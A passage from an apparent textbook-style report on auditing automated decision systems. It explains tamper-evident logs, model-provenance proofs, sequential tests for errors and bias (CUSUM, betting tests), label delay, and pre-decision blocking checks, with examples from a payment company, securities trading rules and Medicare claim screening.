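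A hash chain is awkward when the auditor wants to check a single decision. The auditor must recalculate every step from an early-morning record to the midnight hash, which requires all the later records. A Merkle tree shortens the work. The software hashes each of the day's records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so 1,728,000 records take 21 rounds.

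The company sends the root to the auditor at midnight. When the auditor later asks for a particular payment, the company supplies the record and the 21 hashes needed to recompute the root from it. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the stored root. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 672 bytes. An auditor who samples 60 decisions can check all of them without downloading the day's log.

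A match proves that the record is the one the company committed to at midnight, but not that the record is accurate or the log complete. If the payment software converts a date wrongly and then logs it, the tree preserves the wrong date. Any decision the software never recorded is missing from the tree. To test for omissions, the auditor can use a continuity equation again, comparing the number of records with a second organisation's count, such as that of the bank that carried out the payments.

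The company might also keep two versions of the log and send the root of one to the auditor and the root of the other to a regulator. Each would find that the records they were shown match the root they received. They would discover the deception if they compared roots, which is a reason to make the roots public.

### Proving which model made a decision

Even a sound log can wrongly record that version 12 of a model refused a payment when version 11 did. An auditor with a copy of version 12 can run the payment through it and compare the answers, as long as the model gives the same answer each time. If the company regards the model as a trade secret, it can offer a cryptographic proof instead. It first commits to the model by publishing a value that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For a given decision, it then computes a proof that the committed model produces this output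 from this input, which the auditor can verify without seeing the weights.

If the company also had to supply proofs for customers' decisions, it would find it much harder to answer an auditor's test cases with a fairer model than the one customers get. The obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu and colleagues reported a time below 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019. The payment company makes 500 decisions in 25 seconds and 18,000 in 15 minutes, so it could not prove each one as it happened unless its model were much smaller than GPT-2.

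If the company stores every input and output and commits to them in a Merkle tree, the auditor can later choose 60 decisions at random and demand proofs for those alone. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 15 hours. A 95% chance of catching a substitution that affects one decision in a thousand requires a sample of 3,000, which would occupy the same equipment for a month. The proofs would show that the committed model had produced the stored outputs. The auditor would need other records to establish whether the inputs were accurate and whether the company then did what the outputs said.

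## How a stream of decisions is tested for errors and bias

Once a company records its decisions as they happen, software can test them every day, every minute or one at a time. Ordinary audit statistics assume that the auditor tests the data only once. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If the auditor repeats the test on new data every day, there is another 5% chance of a false alarm each day.

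### The problem of repeated looks

Suppose the payment company tests each day's decisions separately for a quarter, and nothing is wrong. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 90 days is 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%, and the company should expect four or five. If it tests 20 groups of customers separately each day, it should expect one false alarm a day.

Many teams look even more often, testing a rolling window of recent results each time a new one arrives. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran such a test at the 5% level on scores that a language model had given to other models' answers. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 60 runs with a change, 16 of the alarms came before the change. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a single sample will eventually raise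 a false alarm if repeated for long enough.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the tests. If each of the 90 daily tests has only a 0.056% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole quarter is back to about 5%. But the company must decide the number of tests in advance, and stricter tests need more evidence. If it tested after each of the quarter's 155 million decisions, each test could have only about a one in three billion chance of a false alarm.

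### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence instead of starting again with each batch. It comes from industrial quality control, and *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019) credits it to the statistician E. S. Page. According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the version for yes-or-no outcomes had its first major field application in surgery, where it tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

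The auditor first chooses a normal error rate, p0, and a higher rate, p1, that the test should detect. The software keeps a running total and adds each decision's log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better p1 explains the result than p0 does. A wrong decision adds ln(p1/p0), which is positive, and a correct one adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is slightly negative. The software resets the total to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if the total reaches a limit, h.

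Suppose the payment company still hasn't fixed its date fault, so 0.1% of its decisions are wrong, and a second fault raises that to 0.5%.

1. A wrong decision adds ln(0.005/0.001) = 1.609.
2. A correct decision adds ln(0.995/0.999) = −0.00401, so about 401 correct decisions cancel one wrong one.
3. Before the second fault, the average change per decision is 0.001 × 1.609 − 0.999 × 0.00401 = −0.0024. The total keeps falling back to zero.
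4. After it, the average change is 0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 = +0.00406.
5. The average number of decisions between false alarms is at least e^h. The company makes 630,720,000 decisions a year, so for at most one false alarm a year on average, h = ln(630,720,000), or about 20.3.
6. The total climbs from zero to 20.3 in about 20.3/0.00406 = 5,000 decisions. At 20 a second, that takes 250 seconds, or just over four minutes.

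The software makes about 25 wrong decisions in that time. Resetting the total at zero is essential because a single normal day would otherwise leave it at about −4,100, and the new fault would then take 14 hours to bring it back to zero.

The limit in step 5 is very cautious. The total can start to climb only when an error occurs, and errors are rare, so by a rough calculation the real rate is nearer one false alarm in a thousand years. A limit of about 13 would allow one a year and save about a minute and a half. People can also find the limit by simulation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) uses simulation to find the limit that gives a hospital with one operation a day a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year.

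CUSUM is fast only for changes about as large as the one the test was designed to detect. If the error rate rises to 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the average wait for an alarm grows from four minutes to about 16 hours, because the total then tends to fall and reaches the limit only after an unlucky run of errors. If the normal rate is actually 0.3%, the test raises a false alarm roughly every 20 minutes. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) presents a test for use when the normal rate is unknown.

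The test also treats existing errors as normal when p0 includes them, so whoever sets p0 and p1 decides what counts as a fault. With p0 at 0.1%, the test would never report the date fault. If the company had begun with p0 = 0.01% and p1 = 0.1%, the same limit would have caught that fault in about 14,500 decisions, or 12 minutes.

The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. Thirteen bad payments in a row are enough to trigger the alarm, so a single corrupt file from one supplier could set it off. If such files arrive every few weeks as part of normal business, false alarms will be far more frequent than the formula predicts.

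### Label delay

The four-minute detection time also assumes that the company knows immediately whether each decision was right. Statisticians call this knowledge a label, and the wait for it the label delay. Suppose the payment company learns of its errors only when suppliers reconcile their accounts, 30 days after each decision. The first evidence of the second fault then arrives 30 days after the fault begins, and the alarm comes four minutes later. By then the software has made about 259,000 wrong decisions instead of 25. Even a test that needed only one label would save only those last four minutes.

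A test that relies on outcomes can't use a case until its outcome is known. In surgical monitoring, for example, a test based on 30-day survival can't include an operation until a month after it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the "blind period" and cites delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and years for some medical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested one detector with several label delays in a simulation with 300 cases a day. The detector raised an alarm soon after the model began to deteriorate when labels were instant, but raised none before the simulation ended when labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health care.

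A company can get labels earlier by paying people to review decisions. Sixty reviews a day produce only 21,900 labelled decisions a year, so the CUSUM limit falls to 10. The test still needs about 2,460 reviews to detect the rise to 0.5%, which takes 41 days, longer than waiting for the suppliers. At 600 reviews a day, detection takes five days, but the reviews require 20 hours of work a day.

The labels that arrive first may not be typical. Customers complain quickly when the software wrongly refuses a payment, but a thief doesn't report a payment it wrongly approves. An early count would therefore show many wrong refusals and few wrong approvals. A decision can also change the outcome that would have been used to label it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, raises this problem for hospitals. If a model correctly warns that a patient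 will deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning may look false in the record.

### Betting against the system

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur on average, but an auditor who wants to accuse a company of bias needs a guarantee that a fair system will probably never be accused, however long the audit lasts. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) provides one by giving the auditor an imaginary account that starts with $1. The auditor repeatedly bets that the system treats two groups differently, at odds that offer no expected profit if it treats them alike.

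In each round the auditor takes one decision from each group and multiplies the money in the account by

1 + λ(Y0 − Y1)

Y0 and Y1 are the two decisions, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the auditor must fix before seeing the decisions. In the earlier example, the payment company refuses 2% of payments in one district, here called north, and 1% of similar payments in the other, called south. With λ = 1/3, the account grows by a third if the software refuses only the northern payment, shrinks by a third if it refuses only the southern one, and stays the same if both payments get the same decision.

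If the refusal rates were equal, gains and losses would be equally likely and the expected balance would stay at $1. Here gains are about twice as common as losses, and the account reaches $20 after about 1,740 pairs. If each district sends 1% of the company's payments, that takes about two and a half hours.

An auditor who starts with $1 and reaches $1/α has evidence against the system at level α, so $20 is evidence at the 5% level. This follows from Ville's inequality. If many auditors bet against fair systems and each stopped on reaching $20, at most 5% of them could get there, because a larger share would raise the average balance above $1, which fair odds rule out. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every decision, stop at any time, or continue because the result looks promising, and the chance of falsely accusing a fair system is still at most 5%.

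The size of the bet affects the speed of the test. An auditor who used λ = 1/2 in this example would need about 2,400 pairs, because each loss would take more of the account. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start at λ = 0 and adjust it after each round with an algorithm called Online Newton Step, which uses the results so far and limits each bet to half the account. They also prove an upper bound on the expected waiting time that grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the groups' average results, so a gap half as large can take about four times as long to detect.

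Chugg and colleagues tested the method on data about credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. They deliberately used models that violated "equality of opportunity", a standard under which people who merit the same result should have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. They compared the method with permutation tests, which shuffle people between groups to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed. One version repeated the test on each new batch without correcting for the repetition, and another halved the permitted false alarm rate each time.

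The betting test stayed within its false alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false alarm rate. The uncorrected test was faster in a few cases, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. In another experiment, a fair model made decisions for 400 rounds before an unfair one replaced it. The betting test again stayed within its limit, but the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its own. Chugg and colleagues did not compare their method with other sequential tests, so the experiments show its advantage only over repeated one-off tests.

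The method can allow for a tolerance, since auditors rarely care about a tiny gap. The auditor opens two accounts, one for a gap in each direction, and raises an alarm if either reaches $40. The waiting time then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a gap of two points can take about four times as long to establish as a gap of three.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a different sequential test, designed for outside auditors who can only send cases to a model and read its answers. The test can end in a finding of compliance or violation, but audits often ended without a conclusion when the model's gap was close to the tolerance. Equality of opportunity took more cases to test than equal approval rates because the auditor could use only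 cases where the right answer was yes. Testing it also requires labels, so it is subject to label delay. The paper does not claim exact error guarantees for the test's stopping limits.

### What happens on real data

A guarantee about false alarms holds only when the data meet the test's assumptions. In simulations reported in *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect real changes. But *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through a related family of detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The forecasts did not meet the detectors' mathematical assumptions. That paper recommends first running a detector on clean data and reporting how often it raises an alarm, a figure an auditor can easily ask for.

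Real data also changes for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. When interest rates fall, more people repay their mortgages early to refinance, and a model that predicts early repayment will get the total wrong even if it still ranks borrowers correctly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates ranking errors from changes in the total by taking each month's number of early repayments as given and testing only how well the model predicts which loans they were. The paper uses data on 1.3 million loans from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac.

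Banks often chart each month how well a model ranks borrowers. Xu estimated how much that chart would move if the link between the model's scores and early repayment never changed, using the actual loans and number of repayments each month. For a model retrained every January, this movement amounted to 78% of the observed variance in one period (range 57% to 100%) and 70% in a later one (48% to 100%), though these margins of error are wide. Much of the movement on such a chart could therefore occur without any change in that link.

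A test that began in January 2016 signalled in April 2018 that the scores of a model nobody had retrained since 2015 had become less informative. Xu's test restarts every month and compares the results from different starting dates, so that years of good performance can't hide a recent change. However, restarting weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If a model's scores stay equally informative, Xu's test takes at least 20 months on average to raise a false alarm, whereas a betting test from a single starting date has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one.

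### Running estimates of fairness

Runtime monitors show a manager how large the gap between two groups is, which an alarm does not. After each decision, they update an estimate of a fairness measure and give its margin of error. Older runtime monitors check the order of events, such as whether an approval came before a payment. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) explains that these designs can't check fairness between groups because it is a statistical property, so the paper's monitors add counters. These new monitors are passive and only issue warnings.

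Comparing the two districts requires the number of payments and refusals from each. After 1,000 payments from each district, a measured gap of one percentage point has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so there may be no real gap. After 10,000 from each, the margin is about 0.34 points. These margins apply only if the gap is checked once. A monitor on permanent display needs wider margins, because repeated checks against these would eventually show a gap that doesn't exist.

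An average since launch also responds slowly to change. If the districts had equal refusal rates for a year and a one-point gap then opened, the average would move by about 0.003 points on the first day. Using only the latest week would solve that, but the margin of error would be larger because there would be fewer decisions.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *FairMon* that existing monitoring tools have serious shortcomings for this kind of testing because they were designed for other uses. Their tool lets an analyst write a measure such as "the probability of refusal, given the district" directly as a rule, then checks the rule against the stream of decisions.

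Some monitors apply CUSUM to the fairness gap itself. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested this on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after a correction meant to bring the gap below 0.1. The monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never worked. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of simulated deterioration, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.01 to a peak near 0.13, but the excess did not last long enough to trigger an alarm. A deployer who must never exceed 0.1 would need a separate rule to catch brief breaches.

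### Testing without labels

If labels take months to arrive, a company has to look for other signs of trouble. Monitoring without labels gets less research than its practical importance suggests. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists 45 works that aim to detect falling performance and six on monitoring without labels.

The most common substitute is to compare the system's current inputs with earlier ones. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's earlier share, e, with its current share, a:

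PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

In the earlier example, foreign payments grew from 5% to 20% of the total and the error rate more than doubled. The PSI is 0.15 × ln(0.20/0.05) − 0.15 × ln(0.80/0.95) = 0.23. Many banks treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, so they would investigate a month before the first labels arrive. But the PSI would also be 0.23 if the software handled foreign payments perfectly, because the index measures only how much the inputs changed. The 0.2 threshold is a rule of thumb without a known error rate.

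Small faults barely affect the PSI. If the date fault came from a format whose share of payments rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the PSI would be 0.0007. Input measures also have the repeated-looks problem, because companies usually track many inputs at once. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tracked 22 inputs and found occasional alerts before any drift began. It also found no relation between the alerts and the size of the drift.

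Some harmful changes affect the right answers but not the inputs. For example, thieves may learn to make payments that look exactly like honest ones. Solozobov tested a combination of label-free measures on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The measures detected every change in the inputs but missed every change that affected only the right answers, which no measure of the inputs alone could have detected.

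Watching the model's scores instead of its inputs can mislead in the same way. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a shift in scores that caused no extra errors set off one such detector in 97% of runs, while a monitor that counted errors raised an alarm in 0.3%. Other methods use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy. If a model's average confidence is 99%, and its confidence has roughly matched its accuracy in the past, it is probably right about 99% of the time. But a model's confidence may not drop when it misreads a date, and Solozobov warns that these estimates are usually too high when the right answers have changed.

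A company can also mix test cases with known answers into its live traffic. If the payment company sends one test payment a minute, it will soon notice when an update breaks the date conversion for everyone. It would not notice the original date fault, because its test payments would still use the supplier's old format. A company without labels therefore has reason to use both test cases, to detect changes in the software, and input measures, to detect changes in the incoming data.

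Test payments must never be treated as real, the way leftover test data once was at Knight Capital. They also have to look like ordinary payments, just as an auditor's test cases have to look ordinary.

An auditor can also have a second model judge the same cases and count how often the two disagree. Suppose the payment company's second model is wrong on 1% of payments, independently of the first. Once the date fault begins, the two disagree on about 19,000 payments a day. The first model is wrong in only 9% of those, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of an error by the first model. But the fault raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 1.1%, and a CUSUM tuned to that rise, with a limit of 20.3, would detect it in about six hours without any labels.

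Comparing two models' decisions reveals errors only if the models make different mistakes. If both rely on the same program to read dates, and it misreads one, both can give the same wrong answer. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) develops a more elaborate test based on disagreement, with statistical guarantees under certain assumptions, but reports that the test's detection rate varied noticeably between runs.

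The second model can also change. Many companies use a language model as a "judge" to score another system's answers, and if the provider updates the judge, scores may fall even though the system is as good as before. Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people have already scored. Since the cases and the human scores never change, a growing gap between the human scores and the judge's must come from the judge. Li's test, a form of betting, correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs after a switch from one Gemini model to another, and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to the judge's instructions. When the judge and the system change at about the same time, the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge, so the company has to repair the judge before it can trust any result about the system.

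Other records can sometimes serve as labels. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes work by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compared them with an imaging model's predictions. Staff at each hospital can examine the discrepancies and feed confirmed results back into the monitoring. The extracted diagnoses may be wrong, so someone has to audit a sample of them too.

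### Auditing as risk control

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes basing audits on tests of this kind. An auditor would turn each requirement, such as fairness, safety or compliance with a law, into a measurable limit. Software would then continuously estimate the risk that the deployed system exceeds that limit, allowing for missing labels and noisy data, and signal that intervention is needed when the risk becomes too high. The developer would use the findings to update the model. This is a position paper and reports no experiments of its own.

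The paper acknowledges that the first step may be the hardest. It gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for every group. Both relied on the same data, and better statistics could not have settled which standard the courts should use. The paper adds that safety often has no agreed measure.

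One proposal would count an audit as a success if the developer updates the model and the new version passes. Repeated looks then favour the developer, because each new audit is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a model exceeds the limit but has a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck. If the developer makes ten updates that fix nothing and submits each one to a new audit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

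## Checks that stop a decision before it takes effect

All the tests described so far leave a wrong decision in force until someone finds it. In an in-line check, software compares the system's proposed decision with limits that people have set in advance, then releases the decision, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it.

At the payment company, an in-line check for the date fault would compare the converted date with the date in the supplier's original file and hold any payment where the two differ. Wrong decisions would then wait in a queue while engineers repaired the software, so a slow repair would do less harm. The queue would grow by 1,728 payments a day, which about seven people could clear at two minutes per payment. But, as with an embedded audit module, someone would have to think of that comparison before the fault occurred.

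### When blocking is worth the cost

Every useful check also stops some good decisions. Let p be the probability that a decision is wrong, H the harm avoided by stopping a wrong one, and C the cost of stopping a good one. Blocking pays when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

Suppose the fault makes the payment company approve payments to thieves. Each one costs the company $500 it can't recover, and stopping a good payment costs $20 in staff time and complaints. Blocking a payment then saves money on average if p, the probability that the approval is wrong, is above 20/520, or 3.8%. Only 0.1% of all payments are wrong, so the check has to find a group of payments in which errors are about 40 times as common as they are overall.

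Suppose the check flags 90% of the wrong payments and 1% of the good ones. Each day it stops 1,555 wrong payments and 17,263 good ones, so 8.3% of the payments it flags are wrong. The company avoids losses of about $778,000 a day at a cost of $345,000. If the check flagged 3% of good payments instead, only 2.9% of the flagged payments would be wrong, the daily cost would rise to $1,036,000, and the company would be better off without the check.

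Holding payments for review costs less per mistake than refusing them, but the check flags about 18,800 payments a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 627 hours a day, which is the work of about 78 people on eight-hour shifts. The company could afford to hold only some of them, such as the largest.

The formula adds up costs that often fall on different parties. If the company bears H and its suppliers bear most of C, the company will block too many payments when it counts only its own losses.

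### Time limits, failures, overrides and shutdowns

If payments arrive at 20 a second, a check that handles them one at a time has 50 milliseconds for each. That is long enough for software to compare two dates, look up a spending limit or search recent payments for a duplicate. Checking several payments in parallel allows longer tests, but each payment still has to wait for its own result. Slower tests can run after the payment has gone out, when they can limit further harm but can't prevent the first loss.

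The company also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. A system that "fails closed" stops every decision until the check works again, while one that "fails open" lets them all through. In a ten-minute outage, failing closed would delay 12,000 payments and cost about $240,000. Failing open would release about 12 wrong payments and lose $6,000. The company should therefore fail open, unless thieves can cause the crash and send their payments while it lasts. A securities broker, which can lose millions of dollars in a minute, has more reason to fail closed.

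Someone must be able to release good decisions that the check has stopped, but if overriding is too easy, the check is only a warning. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator, distinguishes soft blocks from hard blocks. A trader may override a soft block, preferably through a deliberate step such as entering the order again. A trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, until the limits behind it have been thoroughly reviewed. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to those limits.

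The formula also helps decide when to switch a system off. With the date fault, an hour's shutdown would stop about 72,000 payments to prevent 72 errors, which isn't worth it. But if all the errors involve the suppliers that changed their file formats, 5% of those suppliers' payments are wrong, which is above the 3.8% threshold. The company should then stop automatic payments to those suppliers and keep paying the rest. It can do this only if its software can switch off one group separately.

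### Two rules for securities trading

Before 2011, some American brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identifier without any check by the broker, a practice known as "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), also called Rule 15c3-5 or the Market Access Rule, ended it. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

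Under the rule, brokers must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed the customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an implausible price or size, such as an order for 2 shares at $2,000 from someone who wanted 2,000 shares at $2. The broker must control these checks directly and can't rely on a customer's assurance, but it may assign some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to run them.

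Some firms wanted the limits to count only executed trades, because certain strategies send many orders that never execute. The SEC required brokers to count orders on entry, since a fast program can build up a dangerous position before the broker has processed the results. It allowed brokers to give unexecuted orders less weight, based on a model of how likely they are to execute. A broker that does so must keep checking the model's accuracy, because a model that underestimates executions would let too many orders through.

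The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must also have a throttle that disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. The UK has kept its own version of the regulation.

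A firm may send an order that these controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

The EU regulation also requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so it can cancel one program's orders and leave the others. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so it would not have removed the shares that Knight Capital had already bought. Firms must also plan how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

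An EU regulation requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor a firm's algorithmic trading in real time. The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. A companion regulation for trading venues sets the same limit, on the grounds that alerts should be as close to instantaneous as technically possible. In the SEC's example, the faulty program would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million in five seconds, and a person would still have to respond to the alert. The regulation for firms calls for action "as soon as possible" but sets no number of seconds.

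Both rules still require a yearly review. American brokers must review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply and that the review took place. In the EU, the risk management function writes a yearly validation report, which the firm's internal audit function, if there is one, audits and senior management approves. As part of this process, firms test whether their systems can handle double the peak message count and double the peak trading volume of the previous six months.

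### Harm that no single decision reveals

In the SEC's example, each order is for only $6,000. A check that rejected single orders above $10,000 would pass all 120,000 of them. To stop the program, the broker needs a running total that includes every order already sent.

Trading firms often split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. ESMA warns that limits on each child order are not enough, and expects firms also to check the parent order and the total of its child orders. If a parent order is for 10,000 shares and the program keeps sending child orders for 100 shares each, the check should reject the 101st. This guards against a program stuck in a loop, as Knight's router was.

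Keeping a running total is harder than testing one order, because several computers may be releasing orders at once. Suppose a customer has used $990,000 of a $1 million limit and two orders for $8,000 each arrive together at different computers. If each computer reads the total before the other updates it, both orders pass and the customer ends up at $1,006,000. A single shared counter prevents this but requires orders to be checked one at a time. The SEC also lets a broker divide the limit in advance, for example into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The broker may not then use credit left at one exchange to raise the limit at another, so it may reject good orders while most of the customer's total limit is unused.

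Running totals work when the harm is a sum that should stay below a limit. They are less useful for a disparity, such as the payment company's higher refusal rate in one of two districts. A monitor can detect that the gap is too wide but can't identify which refusals to stop, so the company has to investigate the rule or model that produces the gap.

AI agents raise a similar problem. A gate can require approval before an agent spends money or deletes a file, yet a series of permitted steps may lead to a result nobody would have approved. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, suggests that firms may need to track what autonomous agents do as well as restrict which systems they can reach, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

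### What supervisors have found

Recent reviews suggest that trading firms usually have the required checks but don't always manage them well. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and at many of them an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's own servers.

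The weaknesses mostly concerned who was responsible for the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked. Some firms' simulation tests also lacked sophistication or seemed to omit a wide range of market conditions. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

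The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It doesn't report testing the controls with bad orders or counting the bad orders they had missed. Its finding is therefore better evidence that the controls existed than that they would have stopped a faulty program.

European supervisors carried out a larger exercise in 2024, following a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. ESMA reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices often diverged and were "not always robust". It now expects firms to record at least how often each control is triggered and to use those figures when they review the limits. But if a limit is never triggered, the firm may have sent no bad orders, or the limit may be too high to stop any.

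In the United States, the problem is often the limits that firms set. *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FindKnowDo's summary of FINRA's report, reports that some firms set unreasonable credit and capital thresholds and did not document why they considered them reasonable. If a broker's customer normally trades $1 million a day, a working check with a limit of $1 billion would stop almost nothing.

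### Medicare: screening claims before payment

Medicare, the US government programme that insures mainly people aged 65 and over, processes more than a billion claims a year. For decades it paid most claims promptly and tried to recover improper payments later, an approach called "pay and chase". Recovery often failed because fraudulent providers had closed or spent the money. A 2010 law required Medicare to use predictive analytics, and the Fraud Prevention System began screening claims in mid-2011.

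Medicare has far more time than a broker because it normally waits about two weeks before paying an electronic claim. Software can use that time to compare the claim with the provider's earlier billing and with other providers' patterns. But the early system mainly ranked suspicious providers for investigators. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the system could not yet hold a suspect payment until someone had checked the claim.

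The Department of Health and Human Services reported the savings from the system, and the department's Inspector General, an independent internal auditor, examined the figures.

| Year of operation | Savings the department reported | Savings the Inspector General certified | Certified savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $115.4 million | None | – |
| Second | $210.7 million | $54.2 million | $1.34 |
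| Third | $454 million | $133.2 million | $2.84 |

In the first year, the Inspector General could not determine whether the reported amount was accurate. In the next two years, certified savings were 26% and 29% of reported savings. Much of the difference was money that the department had identified as improper but was unlikely to recover or keep. For example, if investigators find that a clinic overbilled by $1 million, the department can report $1 million in identified savings, but it saves nothing if the clinic is bankrupt.

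Even the certified figures don't show how much blocking alone saved, because they include savings from investigations and from action against providers. The GAO later reported that in fiscal year 2016 the system's automatic checks denied nearly 324,000 claims and saved about $20.4 million, or roughly $63 a claim. Using the screening to decide whom to investigate saved more.

The return per dollar also compares savings only with government spending. It leaves out C, the cost to honest doctors who had to resubmit a claim or wait for their money. Without knowing how many denied claims were valid, nobody can use the formula to tell whether the blocking was worthwhile overall.

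### Whether this is still auditing

An in-line check is a control rather than an audit, because management runs it on its own decisions. A company that replaced its auditors with such checks would have no independent evidence that the checks worked.

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an article on the website of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that audits and manual approvals are too slow for automated systems, which should enforce policies on themselves. A reader objected that this puts governance inside the entity it is supposed to govern, like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, that his proposal was for routine compliance decisions, and that the system would log every decision and pass difficult cases to a person.

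This answers part of the objection, since the machine is enforcing a rule that a human wrote. But someone still has to check whether the software enforces the rule correctly and whether the rule is any good. Chandel writes that his team's systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual reviews, but he gives no measurements that an outsider could verify.

An auditor can examine an in-line check, its settings and its overrides instead of trying to inspect every payment. Under the trading rules, software already tests each order, and people test the software once a year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of brokers' controls as the basis for the chief executive's certification.

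At the payment company, the auditor could start with the settings. The records should show who set each limit, who has changed it since and whether the check was running on every server throughout the period. The auditor can then recalculate the costs and error rates behind the limits. If the check now flags 3% of good payments instead of 1%, it is losing the company money even though it is working as designed.

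Overrides are a good place to look for problems, because in each one a person disagreed with the software. If employees release 5% of the flagged payments, they make about 940 overrides a day. An auditor who reviews a random sample of 300 from the quarter and finds no improper ones can be 95% sure that fewer than about 1% of the quarter's overrides are improper. The auditor may also find that one employee makes most of the overrides, or that staff approve them within seconds.

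The payments that the check wrongly lets through are harder to find. If it catches 90% of wrong payments, about 173 a day still pass, or one in 10,000 of the payments released. By the rule of three, the auditor would need a random sample of about 30,000 released payments to be 95% sure of seeing at least one. Sending the check test payments known to be wrong is more efficient. If it catches 90% of such payments, it should stop about 54 out of 60.

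Blocked payments create the opposite difficulty, because the company never sees what would have happened. A refused payment causes no loss whether or not it was fraudulent, so the check can look successful while stopping mostly good payments. The company can ask suppliers for more evidence, or release a small random share of the flagged payments and follow the results. Releasing 1% would let through about 188 payments a day, of which about 16 would be wrong, at a cost of about $7,800. It would also give the company and its auditor a direct estimate of p.

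## Assessments repeated on a schedule or after a change

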